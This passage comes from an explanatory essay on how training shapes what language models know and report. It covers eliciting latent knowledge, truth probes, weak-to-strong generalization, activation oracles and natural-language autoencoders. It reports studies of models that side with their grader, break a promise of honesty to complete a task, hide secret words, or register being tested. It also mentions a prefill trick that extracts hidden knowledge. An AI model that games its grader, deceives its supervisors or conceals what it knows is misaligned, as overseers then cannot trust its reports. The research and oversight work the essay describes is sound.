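To locate the change, he copied states from one version of a model into the other. From about the middle of the network onward, the improvement came from the states at the tokens after the statement. These tokens lead up to the answer, which suggests a change in how the model reads information out. In earlier layers, the states for the statement itself also contributed, so post-training had changed the representation as well as its use. On their own, these earlier states transferred up to 82% of the improvement in OLMo 2, compared with 19% to 45% in the other three models he traced.

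In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the repair appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before training used any human ratings or automatic checks. This is some evidence against the idea that a model needs a reward beyond text before its answers can follow the truth. The examples that OLMo 2 learned to imitate included 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true or false, but Laubrock found none that asked whether an AI had written a text. This difference is consistent with the results, but it doesn't show which examples caused the repair.

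He therefore fine-tuned the pretrained OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgements about who had written a news article, labelled either correctly or at random. With correct labels, d′ reached 4.28 on new articles of the same kind, 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries. With random labels, it stayed near zero on all three. A small amount of the right training can evidently make a model use a distinction it already represents, much as a second environment restored weak distinctions in Dalla Riva's analysis.

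On the chat messages, though, training with correct labels made the answers worse than chance (d′ = −0.58). A probe could still tell human from AI messages, so the information was still in the model. The answers were reversed because features typical of AI-written news are more typical of people in the chats. Laubrock fitted a probe to news articles in the original pretrained model and applied it to the chats, and it also ranked human and AI messages in the wrong order. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models fine-tuned on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels.

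The training labels were correct about the authorship of every article, so the feedback didn't reflect anyone's false beliefs. But the models learned to respond to signs of authorship in one kind of text. Neander would presumably say that the states behind the answers are about those signs, because the models are sensitive to them, and that the states are accurate on the chats. On Millikan's theory, the states could be about authorship and mistaken on the chats, because past answers succeeded only when they matched the real author. So even feedback based on the facts doesn't settle the disagreement between Neander and Millikan.

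The two theories also differ on whether a state's content can change when fine-tuning leaves the state alone but changes how later processing uses it. Millikan's theory allows new consumers to give an old state new content, while Neander's ties content to the system that produces the state, so a change in use alone would not alter it. Laubrock also cites Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who identified a small set of representations that a model can put into words and found that post-training shapes what they contain. This fits the idea that post-training helps determine which of its information a model can report.

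### Following the grader

Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to follow the process that assigns its rewards, a possibility Højmark and colleagues studied. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that does what they intended.

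The researchers separated the two by changing models' beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and the developers or users prefer another, and in the other set the preferences are the other way round. The documents never describe how a model behaves. If R is the share of answers in the first style, the measure is

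gap = logit R(grader prefers the first style) − logit R(grader prefers the second)

where logit R = ln[R / (1 − R)]. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Describing only one authority's preference at a time didn't work. When a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was told that European law required a certain style, it inferred that the leadership must agree with the law and adopted the style. Describing authorities with conflicting preferences solved this. In a test with short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each of three models had been trained to please.

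Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The gap between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little.

In the clearest example, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and had to break the promise to complete its task. An early version broke it 40% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24% if they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than usual, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so much.

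These results concern behaviour, but there is also some evidence about internal states. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, in which probes found that the model represented training environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic steered the model against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. This is close to what a history-based theory requires, which is a state that carries information about something and leads to reward because the model uses it.

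If so, reinforcement learning can make a state be about something outside the text, because the grader is part of the world. But the grader is not the part of the world that Coelho Mollo and Millière had in mind. A state about the grader also does not have to replace a state about the subject of the question. For example, if the grader checks answers against an accurate atlas, the model still has to get the capital of Australia right.

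## Can a model be trained to report what it knows and not what people would believe?

People can reward a model for true answers only when they can tell which answers are true. If the model knows something its raters can't check, training on their judgements might teach it to say either what it knows or what they would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They looked for a training method that would make a model report its knowledge honestly, however it worked internally.

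### The diamond in the vault

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's many devices. The system's main component is a predictor, which receives the first part of a camera's video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

Some sequences would produce a good video by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people have to judge them by the video. But if the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, it presumably has information about whatever makes the video misleading. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge and want to extract it by asking questions like "Is the diamond still on the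 pedestal?"

They therefore add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in words. Nobody can supply reliable answers for the hard cases, so the obvious plan is to train the reporter on easy ones, where people are confident about what happened. These can include tampering that is clumsy enough for people to notice. The hope is that the reporter will then answer honestly in the hard cases too.

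### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues examine this plan by imagining that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

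One reporter that training could produce is the direct translator. It searches the predictor's variables for the point that contains the diamond, checks which of the human's categories that point belongs to, and gives that answer. Another is the human simulator. It takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude:

direct translator: predictor's variables → location of the diamond → answer

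human simulator: actions and predicted video → what a person would conclude → answer

The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happens | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it out in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber puts a photograph in front of the camera, and it slips | No | No | No |
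| A robber deceives the camera perfectly | Yes | No | Yes |

Training can include the first three cases, but the reporters give the same answers in all of them and so have the same loss. Training on these cases therefore does not select for honesty. The human simulator would then fail in the last case, where the reporter is needed.

Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse, because they give the human simulator a lower loss than the direct translator. Suppose there are 1,000 training questions and each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 99%. If the humans answered every question correctly, both reporters have an average loss of about 0.014 bits. If the humans were fooled on ten questions, the human simulator's loss stays the same, because it predicts their mistakes. The direct translator has a loss of about 6.6 bits on each of those ten, which raises its average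 to about 0.08 bits.

People who know more than the observer could supply better training answers. For instance, an operator could tamper with the vault in a way that would fool an observer, then say what really happened. A reporter that imitates the observer would answer such cases incorrectly. But a reporter that drew the best possible conclusions from human concepts could match the operator's answers and still fail if the system exploited some fact about transistors that no human understands.

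### Penalties and their counterexamples

Since the answers don't tell the two reporters apart, Christiano and colleagues look for differences in how the reporters work. Training could then penalise a feature that only the human simulator has. The researchers want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can describe any plausible predictor, however unusual, for which it would fail.

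Penalising complexity should favour the direct translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only has to locate a few human concepts within the predictor. But the translator's complexity can grow with the predictor, whereas the simulator's depends only on the human. If the predictor represented the vault as fields and particles, a rule for finding a diamond in them could be longer than a description of human reasoning.

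Penalising computation looks more promising, because a human simulator has to draw its conclusions from scratch, while a translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. The penalty could still favour the simulator if the training questions require only inferences that are easy for humans. Simulating a person would then take a fixed amount of computation, and translating from a very large predictor could take more. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less decisive than most, since a cleverly chosen set of harder questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

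Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising inconsistency between answers. Of two nearly identical thefts, a person might be able to spot the tampering in only one. A human simulator would report that theft and not the other, and the inconsistency could reveal that it was a simulator even though each answer looked reasonable. But a reporter could learn to give answers that pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. The researchers expect that such a strategy always exists, although it might take so much computation that honesty would be easier.

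None of these penalties works in every case. When they wrote, Christiano gave perhaps even odds that a worst-case solution was possible.

### Human judgement as the proximal target

The problem has the same structure as the distality problem:

diamond → camera → human judgement → training label → reporter's weights

The reporter's distal target is the diamond, and its proximal target is human judgement about the diamond. Training rewards the reporter for matching that judgement, and where people judge correctly, it can do so by tracking either the judgement or the diamond itself. The raters who all believed that Sydney was Australia's capital were like people watching a misleading camera feed.

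Some of the proposed remedies also resemble solutions to the toad's case. A consistency check requires a reporter to describe an event the same way however it looks on camera, much as Schulte requires a perceptual state to stay the same while the input varies. Balthazar objected that constancy rules out simple proximal contents but not complicated ones. Similarly, a reporter that gives whatever answers would pass human checks is tracking a complicated fact about human judgement.

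Christiano and colleagues assume the predictor knows about the diamond and ask only what the reporter will track. According to Gerlach's notice of a talk by Christiano, they assume this because a model that predicts video may infer the positions and velocities of objects to help it predict the next frame. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they list signs of it. One sign is that some feature of the predictor's computation correlates robustly with the diamond, and this correlation lowers the predictor's loss. This is close to Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions for content. A philosopher could still object that the predictor learned only from video, so the feature might be about future images. That hardly matters to the vault's owner as long as the feature differs between a real diamond and a perfect fake.

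The reporter's case is also easier to study than the toad's. "There's a worm" and "there's a worm-shaped image" describe one mechanism in the toad, which behaves the same on either description. The direct translator and the human simulator are different mechanisms that give different answers when the camera image is misleading, so an experimenter who knows the truth in such a case can find out which one training has produced. This wouldn't settle the philosophical question, because on a history-based theory even a direct translator's answers might have the function of matching human judgement, which is what training rewarded. The direct translator would still track the diamond as a means to that end, so the owner would learn about the theft.

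### Looking for truth without labels

Training a reporter without human labels would avoid the harm those labels can do. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed to find a model's knowledge using only the rule that if a statement is true, its negation is false. They expected few other features in a language model to follow this rule.

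Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". The researchers record the model's state for each, and subtract the average state for its group so that a probe can't simply detect the word "Yes". They then train a linear probe to give each text a probability p of being true, using the loss

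[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min( p(yes), p(no) )²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, and 1 and 0 have a loss of 0. Neither term uses the right answer. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers chose the end that gave the higher accuracy.

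Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after correcting for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models with prompts full of wrong answers. Most were not misled, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model's states was 82.1% before and 83.8% after. This suggests that a model's states can carry the right answer even when its output follows a misleading prompt.

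The method may have found something other than truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe that tracked any yes-or-no property of the questions would have zero loss. For example, a probe could track whether the question contains the letter z. It would give the "Yes" text probability 1 and the "No" text probability 0 if the question contains a z, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe, since a simple probe may not be able to express every property. But the loss gives no reason to expect a probe to track truth rather than some other property.

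This problem has occurred in experiments. Farquhar and colleagues randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to film reviews that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, had to classify as positive or negative. Many of the probes then identified the added word perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance. In a more realistic test, each prompt stated what someone called Alice thought of the review. The probes detected Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

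In another version, Alice stated no opinion about the text in question. Earlier examples in the prompt showed her giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes predicted her wrong answer about companies, while the others predicted the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency tests to have the same weakness. Someone's beliefs are roughly consistent whether or not they are true, and representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Truth directions raised the same difficulty. However, the experiments don't prove that the model represents Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that when the prompt states her opinion, the probe might only detect whether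 the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice.

### Alice's answers in Bob's contexts

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. In addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 34 + 25 = 69.

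Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on prompts that mentioned Alice and tested them on prompts that mentioned Bob. A probe could do well in training by tracking either the correct answer or what the model was about to say, but these differ when the prompt mentions Bob. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it still recovered about three-quarters of the gap, scoring 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

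Probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth, while those on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answers. We would expect this if a model works out the answer first and then adjusts it for the speaker, as in Williams's example of a writer with poor geography. Contrast-consistent search did worse than the best labelled probes. It recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, although its supposed advantage was that it could use questions nobody had answered.

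These results show that a model can contain the true answer while it gives a false one, and that a probe trained on trusted cases can often find it. They are weaker evidence that the probe tracks truth rather than a person's view, because Alice is always right, so a probe for "what Alice would say" would score as well as a probe for the truth. Probes trained on Bob's labels also didn't simply follow the model's output when Alice appeared, which suggests that the models keep information about both sets of answers in both contexts. Separating truth from Alice's view would require Alice to make mistakes that differ from Bob's.

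Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful contexts without having to find the right answer. They recorded how the probes' outputs across all layers normally varied on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case departed from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95. In the vault, such a method could warn the owner that the predictor was reaching its forecast in an unusual way, even if no reporter could explain why.

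### How far a strong student copies a weak teacher

Probes read a model's states from outside. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) instead tested what happens when a capable model is itself trained on flawed judgements. At OpenAI, they fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The small model stood in for human supervisors and the larger one for a future system that knows more than they do. The measure of success was

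share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is what the large model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4-level student trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. The student therefore learned more than the labels contained, presumably because pretraining had already given it a good representation of each task. On the task closest to human feedback, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

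The students copied many of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 60 examples out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 70, they must share at least ten mistakes. Copying also increased during training. Where the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives the same limits mathematically and traces them mainly to the supervisor's quality and to training that fits its labels too closely.

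Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the added term raised the recovered share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Larger students also copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

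This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to human supervisors. A large language model probably has no ready-made representation of a small model's mistakes, so imitating them is hard to learn. It is much more likely to represent what people believe, since this helps it predict their writing. Imitating people could therefore be much easier to learn than imitating GPT-2, because pretraining would already have supplied most of what is needed. Burns and colleagues list this as an important limitation of their set-up.

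### Models that answer questions about another model's states

Later researchers have trained reporters that answer in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of language models to take another model's states as input. They added the recorded states to the oracle's own activations at placeholder tokens, then asked a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" They took the training answers from things they could look up, such as the instructions a chatbot had received, the correct label for a text, or the words just before or after the recorded states. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a more recent recipe, in which 37.5% of the examples concern the user and another 37.5% concern the surrounding text.

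An oracle could answer such questions well without reporting anything the model had concluded. It could reconstruct the text from the model's states and then answer as any reader of the text would. Researchers call this text inversion. It works like the human simulator, which reconstructs what the observer saw and draws the observer's conclusion. Checking an oracle therefore requires information that the model has but the text lacks.

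Karvonen and colleagues took some of their tests from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a study of models trained to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. In one set, each model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal states. Cywiński and colleagues got their best results with a much simpler method. They began the user's message with words such as "The secret is" and had the model finish it, which could lead it to reveal what it was hiding.

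Another test used models fine-tuned on the biographies of 100 invented people. The prompt gave only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva", and the question might be about her favourite food. Oracles for three openly available models answered correctly about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The prompt contained none of these facts, so text inversion can't explain the correct answers, though most answers were wrong.

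An oracle's answers also give little indication of when it is guessing. Karvonen and colleagues found that it often answers wrongly because it has not learned to express uncertainty, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a mismatch between the uncertainty in the states and the confidence in the written answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a concept can be present in the states without the oracle being able to put it into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept does not show that the concept is absent.

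*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to report on the model's states, which it can access directly. This avoids the need for an outside decoder but doesn't by itself rule out a human simulator, since the persona could learn to say what people would expect an honest character to say.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the state

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the human answer as the training target. At Anthropic, they trained two models together. A verbalizer describes a state h in words, z, and a reconstructor tries to recover the state from the words alone. Both train to reduce

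loss = average of ‖ h − reconstruction(z) ‖²

so a description is good if it preserves what was in the state. People's opinion of the description plays no part in this formula. It has some influence through the starting point, because the two models first learn from summaries of texts that another model wrote. This first stage lets the descriptions account for 30% to 40% of the variation in the states, and the main stage raises the figure to between 60% and 80%.

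One check tested whether a description matched something the model used. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the description of its state at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description, then reconstructed a state from each version and added the difference to the model's real state. When the added difference was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the method worked only about half the time. Another check came from a failure in which the model answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

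A description of what the model believes is harder to check. According to some descriptions, Claude believed it was being tested, though it had not said so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they cannot check such a belief independently. Instead, they checked that these descriptions were more common for tests than for real conversations, and became rarer when they made the tests more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the descriptions would have passed the same checks if the model's state registered only how artificial a prompt looked. The descriptions also make false claims about the text itself, such as naming a king it never mentions. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), these false claims don't become rarer with training.

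Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on facts that they could verify and that a model seemed to register but could not report. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, blog posts, extracts from old books and essays by learners of English, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language. With almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own states than from the text. This is good evidence that the descriptions bring out information about writers that Qwen does not use in its ordinary answers. The verbalizer may still have worked out some of the answers itself from traces of the text. Claude Opus 4.8 could answer much better from the text alone, so stronger models need different tests.

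The descriptions were less useful for explaining why Qwen made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing marked the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions and a wrong one in the 31st. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether it had caused the error. Neither longer training nor better versions of the method made the descriptions better at predicting the result. The states may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

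Longer training made some descriptions less informative even as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that text inversion could explain this. A description that repeats the original text would satisfy the training objective, because the reconstructor starts as a copy of the model's earlier layers and could recompute the state from the text. Such a description would be accurate but would reveal nothing about how the model had interpreted the text.

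To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training stage in which a judge model rewarded claims it could verify from the text and penalised those it could show to be false. Accuracy improved substantially. But when they applied these rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge could check claims only against the text it was given, so the rewards again trained the model partly to satisfy an observer.
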